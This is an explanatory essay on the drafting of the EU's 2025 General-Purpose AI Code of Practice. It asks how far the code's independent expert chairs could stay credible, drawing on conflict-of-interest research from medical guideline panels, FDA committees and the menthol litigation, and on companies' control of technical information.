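# Can independent expert chairs keep AI safety codes technically credible under industry pressure?

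## AI safety codes and the people who chair them

A code of practice is a voluntary text that sets out how companies can meet broader legal duties. The main example in artificial intelligence is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the European code"), which gives developers of large AI models a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen outside experts wrote it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The developers commented on each draft, lobbied over the wording and then decided whether to sign.

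AI companies know their own models, tests and costs far better than any professor or policy researcher can, so the chairs get much of their information from the people they are supposed to constrain. The chairs also cannot force companies to sign. Asking for too much may keep important companies out, but asking for too little commits signatories only to what they already do. The chairs' names go on the cover, and readers who cannot judge a clause on model testing for themselves will take those names as a reason to trust it, whether or not industry pressure has weakened it.

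### What the European code is for

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and are typically the language models behind chatbots. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the market. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* of July 2024 summarises providers' duties. Article 53 requires all providers to keep technical documentation, pass information to firms that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. They must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, assess and mitigate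 the systemic risks, protect the models and their hardware against attack, and report serious incidents.

Whether Article 55 covers a model depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. By the time the code appeared, the nine experts responsible for safety were worried about the threshold. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that they had drafted for about 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to keep the scope narrow because they had no power to do so themselves.

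Article 55 does not specify how to test a model, who should test it or how much risk is too much. Article 56 requires the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers, to encourage and facilitate the drawing-up of codes of practice, which can fill these gaps.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have by other routes. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. If the drafting had failed, or the AI Office had found the result inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules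 itself. A company can therefore refuse the code but not the underlying duties, which gives the chairs somewhat more leverage than the word "voluntary" suggests.

### How the experts came to write it

The AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024 and ran a public consultation alongside it, which drew almost 430 submissions. It divided the work among four groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risks, technical measures against them, and providers' internal risk management and governance. Those three groups eventually wrote a single Safety and Security chapter. On 30 September, nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening meeting, including people from providers, firms that build on their models, civil society groups and academia.

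Three drafts followed, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants could respond to each in working-group meetings or in writing. Providers, as the code's main addressees, also met the chairs in separate workshops, and the AI Office promised to share the minutes with everyone else. The chairs worked unpaid and on a tight schedule. The first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and the chairs released the second draft five weeks after the first. The third came about three weeks later than planned. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), notes that the process then missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025.

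The final text, much changed from the early drafts, appeared on 10 July 2025. Most leading Western providers signed it, though Meta refused. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, published their assessment that the code was adequate. The duties themselves began to apply the next day. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement could begin a year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market.

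The legal basis has since changed slightly. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under one wording of the European Union's *Article 56*, probably the amended one, the Commission makes the assessment while taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The drafting method has stayed the same, however, and independent experts again prepared the text of a second code under the Act, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

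### The thirteen chairs and their task

The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced the chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024. The backgrounds below are as of that month.

| Working group | Name and role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair (transparency) | AI researcher; director of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
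| | Alexander Peukert, co-chair (copyright) | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt |
| | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair (transparency) | Researcher on the societal impact of AI models, Stanford |
| | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair (copyright) | Law professor, University of Ottawa |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | Associate professor of AI, Medical University of Vienna |
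| | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Postdoctoral researcher on standards for frontier AI, Oxford |
| | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Systems designer; formerly at the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Professor, Université de Montréal; founder of the Mila institute; 2018 Turing Award |
| | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Founder of the KIRA Center, a Berlin AI policy non-profit |
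| | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Doctoral candidate, Cambridge; co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute as a government adviser |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Fellow at Stanford; Member of the European Parliament 2009–2019 |
| | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Researcher on AI regulation; formerly deputy director of the research group GovAI |
| | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Doctoral candidate in computer science, Stanford |

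The nine people in groups 2 to 4 wrote the safety chapter. None of their official biographies lists a current job at a provider, and none describes its subject as a lawyer, although the chapter had to turn statutory duties into workable commitments. In their July 2025 statement, they mention "challenging legal constraints" and difficult trade-offs. They also call their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. The remark about trade-offs is more informative than this praise of their own work, but they do not explain which compromises were technical judgements and which were concessions.

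In the call, the AI Office gave the chairs three main tasks: synthesising the participants' submissions, moderating the discussions and producing the drafts. Much of the time this may have been secretarial work, but drafting also required the chairs to choose between positions when participants disagreed. The AI Office wanted a final code that reflected the submissions as far as possible and also put the law into effect convincingly. It hoped that participants would reach consensus but set out no voting rule for cases in which those aims conflicted, so it fell to the chairs, as drafters, to settle the wording.

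The AI Office had also planned to name one chair to coordinate all four groups. The published list does not include one, and the code was published as three separately authored chapters. By July 2025 the European Commission was describing the whole code as the work of "13 independent experts", which credits them with much more than synthesis.

### Strict, sound and believable

People arguing about safety codes often confuse three properties that can vary separately. Stringency is how much a commitment demands, which depends on what a company must do, who must do it, by when, and how much discretion the text leaves the company. Technical quality is whether a measure is well specified, feasible, supported by evidence and likely to reduce the risk it is meant to address. Technical credibility is the justified trust of informed outsiders that a text is based on the evidence and not on the interests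 of those it binds.

The safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires adequately qualified outside evaluators to test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company may skip the outside testing only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets the chapter's conditions, or if the company searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing test as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

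The clause is fairly strict because it gives part of the testing to people outside the company, though the two exemptions weaken it. The chairs improve the clause by specifying that evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, skill in running tests, and adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They also say that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. Much still depends on how "adequate" is interpreted, and the clause can only work if there are enough competent evaluators.

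If the chairs had removed the exemption for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one, the clause would have become stricter. This would have improved the clause if competent evaluators are plentiful. If they are scarce, it would plausibly have made the clause worse, because companies would have had a reason to hire incompetent evaluators or to delay a release on grounds unrelated to its risk.

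Credibility depends on why the exemption was included. The same wording could reflect an honest judgement that few evaluators are available or a favour to companies that did not want outsiders near their models. Outsiders therefore need to know who asked for the exemption, what evidence they offered and who decided. If outsiders have good reason to trust the chair, that trust can partly make up for missing information. The chair's fame alone is not enough, because winning a Turing Award does not show that 20 business days is the right number.

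### Independent of whom?

The AI Office, the Commission and the chairs themselves all used the word "independent". It means little until one adds from whom.

Independence usually means independence from the companies. Samwald and colleagues use this meaning for outside evaluators in their glossary, which requires that evaluators have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and be free of its control when they reach conclusions. The AI Office set a wider condition for the chairs, who could have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality and had to declare their interests.

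Independence from the appointing authority is harder to establish. The AI Office selected the chairs, organised their meetings, worked with them on the consistency of the text and then helped to judge whether the text was adequate. A chair with no ties to industry could still feel pressure to give the Commission the code it needed, one that was finished soon and that large companies would sign. This was a practical concern because the EU's priorities moved towards competitiveness and simpler rules after it had adopted the Act, as Marcelin and Apraxine describe. The nine safety chairs did criticise the Commission openly in their July 2025 statement, calling for far more staff at the AI Office, including 100 people in its safety unit, and for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. This is some evidence that they could speak freely, but they published the statement on the day the finished code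 came out, so it reveals little about how free they were while drafting.

A chair's prior commitments can also limit their independence. Zacherl and Rajkumar helped to build a government institute that tests AI models. Schaake had written a book, *The Tech Coup*, on the power of technology companies. These are not financial conflicts, and the AI Office would probably have struggled to find people who knew the subject well but had no views on it. Still, people who have worked for years on model testing may overrate what tests can show. A company that dislikes a clause can also cite the drafter's background against it, whether or not the clause is sound.

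### Why look at medical and environmental committees

A single code with a single set of chairs gives researchers very little to compare, but medicine and environmental regulation have a much longer record. For decades, drug regulators, clinical guideline bodies and environmental agencies have asked panels of outside experts to weigh contested evidence while the affected industries supplied data and argued their case. There are enough of these panels for researchers to compare members with and without company ties, or to check how often agencies follow their advice.

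Expert advisory committees are an imperfect comparison because they mostly advise on evidence, such as whether a drug works or at what concentration a pollutant does harm. A public authority then makes a decision that binds the company. The chairs of an AI safety code write the duties themselves, and each company may decline them. A medical chair can concentrate on whether the panel has read the trials correctly, while a code's chair must also guess what the companies will accept, in a field with much less settled evidence.

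Research on how financial ties affect an expert's judgement probably applies fairly well to the chairs of AI safety codes, because it concerns people more than procedures. Research on how a chair sways a committee's vote applies less directly to chairs who drafted the text themselves and had no vote to win. Advisory committees offer little guidance on a company's freedom to opt out. Other voluntary agreements are closer comparisons, including the safety commitments that AI companies have made elsewhere.

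## Conflicts of interest: how chairs are vetted and what conflicts do to advice

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, financial or other, that could bias a person's professional judgement. Someone with a conflict can still judge fairly, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular chair has done so. Organisations that convene experts therefore try to vet them before the work begins.

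### What the European chairs had to declare

The European AI Office barred chairs from having any financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality, but left nearly all decisions about how to apply the ban to its own judgement. It did not specify in its call how far back a declaration should reach, how many shares were too many, whether a grant to an applicant's university counted, or what would happen if an interest came to light partway through the drafting. It told applicants only that it "might" publish appointees' declarations.

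It does not seem to have done so. In its short biographies, the European Commission states that Alexander Zacherl once worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but not whether any of the thirteen owned shares in a provider or held a grant from one. There may well have been nothing to disclose, but outsiders have to rely on the AI Office's assurance.

The Commission was much more exact a year later, when it recruited 60 experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) barred anyone from joining while working for, or under contract to, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Candidates had to list five years of jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and seats on scientific boards. They also had to list research support, including support that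 went to their institution, current investments and any relevant circumstances of close relatives. The Commission promised to publish the selected experts' declarations, and it could dismiss anyone who stopped meeting the conditions.

People who have worked at an AI company could still serve on this panel, but the job would appear on a public form, where critics could judge whether it mattered. For academics, the question about institutions is probably the most useful, since a professor who has never consulted for a technology company may still work in a laboratory that such a company partly funds.

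Haste may explain part of the difference. Applications to chair the European code closed on 25 August 2024 and the opening meeting was on 30 September, which left about five weeks to select and vet thirteen people. But drafting then lasted nine months, and the AI Office would have needed little time to publish declarations it already held.

The chairs were not paid, so they did not depend on the Commission for income, but someone else had to support them during the weeks they spent on the code. That makes their employers' interests more important, and a biography usually includes the least information about those interests. Members of the scientific panel, by contrast, receive a fee when they take on specific tasks.

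### The rule for medical chairs, and how often it fails

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, published standards for clinical practice guidelines, which recommend to doctors how to treat a condition. *Conflict of Interest Policies for Organizations* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) compared these standards with the policies of 37 organisations that write guidelines. Under the standards, the chairs and co-chairs of guideline groups should have no conflicts of interest. Other members should be free of conflicts "whenever possible", and those with conflicts should make up no more than a minority. The Institute allowed some members to have conflicts because it accepted that some groups cannot work without specialists who earn much of their income from the services that the guideline covers.

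The distinction makes sense because an expert with company ties can inform a committee, as a witness or as one of fifteen members, without setting the agenda or deciding the wording.

Organisations took up the rule slowly and then often broke it. Norris and colleagues found that only 17 of the 37 had a public policy on conflicts in guideline work, and that none met all seven of the standards they checked. Brems, Davis and Clayton repeated the exercise for guidelines from 2018 and 2019 in *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* (2021). By then 36 of 46 organisations had a policy, but only 15 barred everyone with a conflict from chairing. Another seven allowed a conflicted co-chair if another co-chair had no conflict. Brems and colleagues also looked for disclosures in five guidelines from each organisation, and found that ten of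 the 15 that barred conflicted chairs had broken their own rule at least once.

The record on ordinary members is no better. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Campsall, Colizza and colleagues, 2016) surveyed organisations about their procedures, and 60 described them. Of these, 39 required a chair without conflicts and 41 required most members of each committee to have none. Yet 25 of the 41 had published a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies. Only 15 of the 60 had a procedure for dealing with a breach.

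These figures probably overstate deliberate rule-breaking. Campsall and colleagues asked about policies in late 2013 and early 2014 but looked at guidelines from 2012, so some organisations may have adopted their rule in between. Brems and colleagues counted every interest an author disclosed, including any the organisation had judged irrelevant. Even so, a written rule is weak evidence that a given chair is free of conflicts.

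Researchers could find these breaches only because the guidelines included disclosures. Nobody outside the Commission can currently check the European code in the same way.

### How much conflicts change recommendations

It is hard to show that conflicts of interest change what experts recommend. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the research up to March 2011 and found twelve studies. They showed that company ties were common among guideline authors, but none measured the effect on recommendations, beyond individual cases in which a guideline happened to suit its authors' interests. In one survey, 7% of guideline authors thought their company ties had influenced their own conclusions, while 19% thought such ties had influenced their colleagues. These figures could both be accurate, because several people can have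 the same colleague in mind, but they are still a reason for caution about letting experts decide for themselves which of their interests matter.

Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) later produced better estimates by pooling the available comparisons in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations*. They estimated that clinical guidelines with conflicted authors were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device in question as guidelines without them. The 95% confidence interval for this relative risk (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 0.93 to 1.69.

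If 50% of panels without conflicts reach a favourable recommendation, the best estimate for panels with conflicts is 63%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to about 85%. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023) point out in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* that this range includes the possibility that conflicts make favourable recommendations slightly less common. The pooled estimate is based on only 86 guidelines.

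Nejstgaard and colleagues estimated a relative risk of 1.20 for advisory committee reports, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.45. When they combined guidelines and committee reports with opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the estimate was again 1.26, and the interval narrowed to 1.09 to 1.44. That interval excludes "no effect", but it comes from pooling very different kinds of document. Conflicts probably tilt recommendations somewhat towards the companies, but how much is very uncertain.

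Genevieve Pham-Kanter had far more data because she studied individual votes. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), she analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines, from 1997 to 2011. She separated members with ties only to the company whose drug was under discussion from members who also had ties to its competitors. Her results are odds ratios, which multiply the odds of a favourable vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no). An odds ratio of 1.49 raises a 50% chance of a yes to about 60%.

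| Source | Experts compared with those without ties | Ratio | Favourable share, if 50% without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nejstgaard and colleagues | Guideline authors with conflicts | Relative risk 1.26 | 63% (47% to 85%) |
| Nejstgaard and colleagues | Advisory committees with conflicts | Relative risk 1.20 | 60% (50% to 73%) |
| Pham-Kanter | Voters with ties to the drug's maker only | Odds ratio 1.49 | 60% |
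| Pham-Kanter | Voters with ties to the maker and its competitors | Odds ratio 1.16, not statistically significant | 54% |
| Pham-Kanter | Voters on advisory boards for the maker only | Odds ratio 4.97 | 83% |

The members with ties to the most companies were therefore not the ones who most favoured the drug's maker. One explanation is that their competing loyalties roughly cancel out. Another is that companies all seek out the same few leading specialists, who can risk displeasing any one of them.

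Even if ties to competing companies cancel out in drug regulation, that is little reassurance for an AI code. Approving one company's drug may reduce a competitor's sales, but loosening a clause in a safety code benefits every provider bound by it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which reports on a joint investigation with fellow campaign group LobbyControl, describes confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked for the same change to the European code in identical wording. A chair with modest ties to five providers may therefore be no less likely to favor looser rules than a chair with a tie to one.

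### Why the numbers do not prove cause

Drug companies tend to hire consultants who already believe in their drugs. A cardiologist hired this way would have voted for the drug without the money, but a researcher comparing votes will still find that people with ties to the company vote more favourably. This is called confounding, where a third factor, here the expert's prior belief, influences both the tie and the vote.

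Confounding can also hide an effect. If companies prefer to hire the most eminent specialists, who also know a drug's weaknesses best, the money may make those specialists more likely to favour approval while their knowledge makes them less likely to, so the comparison shows no effect. Researchers can adjust for what they have recorded, such as the year of a meeting, but they seldom know what an expert thought before the first contract. An experiment that assigned consultancies randomly would largely settle the question, but it is unlikely to be run.

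Pham-Kanter's comparison partly resolves this difficulty. If ties merely reflected enthusiasm for new medicines in general, members with ties to several companies should also have voted more favourably, and they did not clearly do so. But a member who works for only one company may have chosen it out of enthusiasm for its product.

In *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) looked at 16 publications in which expert panels had revised the definitions of common diseases. Ten widened the definition, so that more people would count as ill, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Among the 14 panels that disclosed interests, an average of 75% of members had ties to industry, and 12 of the panels had chairs or lead authors with ties. Without a proper comparison group, the study can't show that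 these ties led panels to widen definitions, though the pattern looks suspicious because a wider definition means more customers for industry.

Company ties were so common that the study had almost no panels without them for comparison. On the one panel that narrowed its definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, the chair and 88% of the members had company ties. The panel on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder widened its definition even though its chair had no ties. Moynihan and colleagues showed that panels with many company ties often widen definitions without rigorously assessing the harms, but they could not show that the ties were the reason.

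Campsall and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether rules help. They counted how many of 18 possible procedures for managing conflicts each organisation used. Each additional procedure was associated with 9% fewer positive recommendations and 32% more negative ones for patented products, which are usually the most profitable. If this relationship holds across the range, an organisation with five more procedures would issue nearly 40% fewer positive recommendations for such products. The same objection applies, since organisations that write thorough policies may be more sceptical of new drugs to begin with.

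### Evidence on chairs in particular

Almost none of this research examines chairs separately. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2013) did so in *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control*, which covered 13 guidelines on drugs for type 2 diabetes. Of the 12 with a designated chair, six had a chair with a financial interest in a drug company. In four of those six, the company made a patented drug that the guideline recommended. Norris and colleagues found no link between the drugs recommended and the financial interests of either the chairs or the other authors.

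This is too little evidence to be reassuring. It covers only twelve chairs, and the researchers counted a drug as recommended if it was suitable for any group of patients, even under heavy restrictions. The data would not have shown whether a chair had moved a favoured drug from third choice to first.

The case for stricter rules for chairs therefore has to be inferred from their powers. If money sways a member's vote, it can presumably sway a chair's choices about the agenda, the summary and the wording. The argument is stronger for the European code, whose chairs wrote the text, than for a committee whose chair has one vote among many.

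### The contractors who worked for the chairs

Thirteen unpaid experts could not process hundreds of submissions alone. *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that external consultants would manage the drafting process, before the AI Office had invited anyone to apply as a chair. The contract went to a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

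In spring 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that all three had ties to providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, during the drafting. The consulting firm Accenture, which had bought Intellera in April 2024, advertised itself as a key partner to companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay CEPS between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and get a say in its research priorities.

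Some of these interests may favour stricter rules. Wavestone also advised companies on how to comply with the AI Act, and a consultancy may earn more from that work when the rules are demanding. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem politically and democratically. He wanted to know whether the consortium had declared them to the Commission and whether anyone had checked.

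Wavestone did not answer the campaigners' questions about conflicts of interest and declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. Intellera and CEPS did not respond, and neither the Commission nor the AI Office replied before the report came out.

How much the ties mattered depends on what the contractors did. The AI Office had described their work as logistical and administrative, although its examples included "consolidating inputs". People who dealt with the consortium told the campaigners that it prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised the written comments that fed into the drafting. The first draft drew 354 submissions and the second followed five weeks later, so whoever wrote the summaries could have influenced what a busy chair noticed. But nobody has presented a summary that misrepresented a submission, and the chairs may have read the important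 submissions in full.

In June 2025, the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they relied on the Commission's own tender specifications, which ruled out bidders with interests that could harm the performance of the contract. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that, according to the groups, the Commission had still not answered their follow-up questions.

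They also had a precedent in the Commission's hiring of a division of the investment company BlackRock to study banking regulation. Keating reported in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* that the Ombudsman ruled the Commission had not properly considered the conflict of interest. After cases like this, the EU tightened its procurement law. The law now excludes bidders with professional conflicts of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*.

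The EU Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, does not seem to have ruled on the code's contractors. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into AI, none about the contractors. One concerns possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code of practice, including on reporting energy use. She may have closed the contractor complaint or declined to take it up. The finished code appeared about five weeks after the complaint, so even a quick finding would probably have come too late to affect the text.

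Anyone who filters evidence for the chairs therefore needs to meet conditions similar to theirs, and ideally the chairs would know what interests their assistants have.

### Conflict rules as a weapon against strict experts

Companies can also turn conflict rules against experts who favour tougher regulation. The clearest example concerns menthol cigarettes in the United States.

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco and created the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee to advise it. The industry got three nonvoting seats. Voting members could not take money from tobacco companies while they served or in the 18 months before. Jonathan Samet, an epidemiologist, chaired the committee, and one of its first tasks was a report on menthol.

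In February 2011, weeks before the report was due, the tobacco companies R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which made the leading menthol brand, sued the agency. They objected to Samet and two other members, Neal Benowitz and Jack Henningfield. The companies pointed to members' work as expert witnesses in lawsuits against tobacco manufacturers and as consultants to drug companies that sold products to help smokers quit. They argued that people with such interests stood to gain from a harsh report. The agency had reviewed the members' interests before appointing them and found no reason to exclude them. In March the committee concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health.

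The companies won at first. In *Lorillard v. Food and Drug Administration* (2014), Judge Richard Leon held that the three members had conflicts of interest, ordered the agency to reconstitute the committee, and barred it from using the menthol report. An appeals court threw out his decision in January 2016, in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. Food and Drug Administration*, without deciding whether the members had conflicts. It held that the companies had no standing to sue, which in US law requires an actual or imminent injury. The companies feared stricter regulation in future, misuse of confidential documents that the members had seen, and a report shaped to support the members' testimony in other cases. The judges considered these harms too remote or speculative.

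By then almost five years had passed since the companies sued, and for about 18 months the agency could not use its committee's report. The agency's scientists published their own evaluation in 2013 and also concluded that menthol cigarettes probably pose a greater risk to public health than other cigarettes. This suggests that the members' outside work did not determine the committee's finding, although the scientists knew the committee's views when they wrote.

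The companies' argument was self-serving, but it had some merit. Fees for expert testimony are a financial interest by any ordinary definition, and it is hard to defend a rule that counts money from only one side. But tobacco companies had been in court for decades, and many of the people who knew most about smoking had testified against them. Excluding everyone with money from either side would have deprived the committee of much of its expertise, to the companies' benefit.

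Something similar could happen to the chair of an AI code. A provider could try to discredit a strict clause by looking for a drafter who had advised a testing company or given paid evidence in a lawsuit over a chatbot. The vague European condition would make this easier, since a critic can present almost anything as an "other interest" that affects impartiality. Exact criteria and published declarations would give a chair some protection, because providers would have to raise their objections at the start rather than after seeing a text they disliked.

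### Opinions, careers and research money

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, had signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Daniel Privitera, one of his vice-chairs, was lead writer of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Neither fact suggests a financial motive, but both men had taken public positions on the subject of the code. People disagree about whether that counts as a conflict of interest.

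Those who count intellectual commitments as conflicts of interest can point out that people may overrate the tests they have worked on. A researcher who has long argued for a certain kind of test will also gain citations, grants and standing if a code requires it. In their 2011 review, Norris and colleagues noted suggestions that intellectual conflicts may influence guideline authors far more than financial ones, but they found no data on the question.

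A little evidence comes from a review of breast cancer screening guidelines, cited by Lima and colleagues. Guidelines were more likely to recommend routine screening if the lead author had recently published more on breast cancer. A lead author's role is fairly similar to that of a chair who drafts. Panels with a radiologist had about six times the odds of recommending screening, but the interval ran from 0.57 to infinity, so the estimate is nearly uninformative. Confounding is again a problem, since people who have studied a disease closely may recommend screening because they know more about it.

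Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy, however, argued in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that it is a mistake to treat beliefs and experience like money. A person can sell shares or end a consultancy but cannot stop having views. If every opinion is a conflict, then all experts have conflicts, and financial ties start to look like just another bias. Opinions are also easier for outsiders to take into account. Bengio's were public, so anyone could read the draft with them in mind, whereas an undeclared shareholding would have been invisible.

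Bero and Grundy have the better argument about opinions, but it does not cover every interest that people call non-financial. Research funding falls between the financial and the non-financial. A grant from a company, or from a foundation with strong views, does not usually enrich a professor personally, but it pays for staff and keeps a laboratory open. Much research on AI governance depends on a few philanthropic funders who are worried about catastrophic risks. GovAI, where Markus Anderljung was deputy director, has received large grants from one of them, Open Philanthropy. A researcher with that kind of support might hesitate to conclude that a risk the funder cares about is small, just as one with company money might hesitate to conclude that it is large. Researchers should declare both kinds of funding.

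Whether a chair or the chair's institution would gain materially from a particular clause is a more useful test than whether the chair has opinions. The European code, for example, requires outside evaluators. A chair can believe in outside testing without having a conflict, but one who owns part of a company that sells such tests has a financial conflict, however sincere the belief, and should not draft the clause.

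Declarations of interest do not work well for opinions, because few people think of their own views as interests. Norris and colleagues examined 13 diabetes guidelines. Nine came from organisations with an accessible conflict policy, and five of those policies covered non-financial interests, but no guideline author disclosed any.

A more promising remedy is for the appointing authority to choose chairs and vice-chairs who disagree with each other, so that every draft has to satisfy someone inclined to object. The European Commission's stated priorities in choosing the thirteen were expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. They did not include a range of views about AI risk. A vice-chair who openly doubted the danger of catastrophe might have slowed the drafting, but would also have made it harder for a company to dismiss the safety chapter as the work of one camp.

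## Getting technical information from the companies being regulated

A chair with no ties to industry may know too little about how companies test and protect their models, because the people who understand this best mostly work at those companies. Strict conflict-of-interest rules remove one source of bias but can leave a chair more reliant on what companies choose to disclose.

A provider decides which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to try to elicit them, and which results to publish. Outsiders can test a released model through its public interface, but they rarely get the version without safeguards. They know even less about security, such as how well a company guards a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of the defences would help a thief. The provider's own engineers can best estimate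 the cost of complying with a clause, and outsiders see neither their figures nor their assumptions.

The public record may have been shrinking while the chairs were drafting. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* reports that in June 2025 a group including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu wrote to the Commission's president that major providers had drastically cut back transparency and the rigour of safety testing around releases. The European AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists "industry best practice" and providers' expertise among the chairs' sources, alongside research and the views of working-group members.

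### How a company can use what it knows

A company can mislead a chair without lying. Suppose it tests whether its model can break into a computer network. With no extra tools, the model succeeds in 5% of attempts, but with specialised software and more time, it succeeds in 40%. If the company shows the chair only the first result, the chair may conclude that a quick, cheap test is good enough for the code.

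In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied when decision-makers can rely on informants who can withhold facts but can't falsify them. Decision-makers who know which facts a company holds can treat silence as bad news, so the company gains little by hiding anything. Those who don't know what to ask for can still do well if the informants have opposing interests, because one will reveal what another would like to hide. The European chairs had no public list of the tests that providers had run, and the civil society groups that wanted stricter rules mostly lacked the inside knowledge to contradict a provider.

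Cost claims are harder to check than test results because they are forecasts. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion piece by Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), describes companies' habit of complaining first and complying later. Google once said it could not handle requests to remove personal information under the EU's "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers have repeatedly called new emission limits excessive and then met them.

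These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Nemitz and Oueslati chose cases in which the complaint turned out to be wrong, and compliance may have become cheaper as companies learned how to do it. A chair should still take cost claims seriously and ask for the figures behind them, such as the staff hours the provider spent on its last outside evaluation.

Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the drafting, said in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025) that large technology companies have a lot of leverage in telling regulators what is technically possible. Part of this leverage comes from the companies' own past decisions, because a provider that has never built a secure way for outsiders to test its models can honestly say that it can't offer one by next month.

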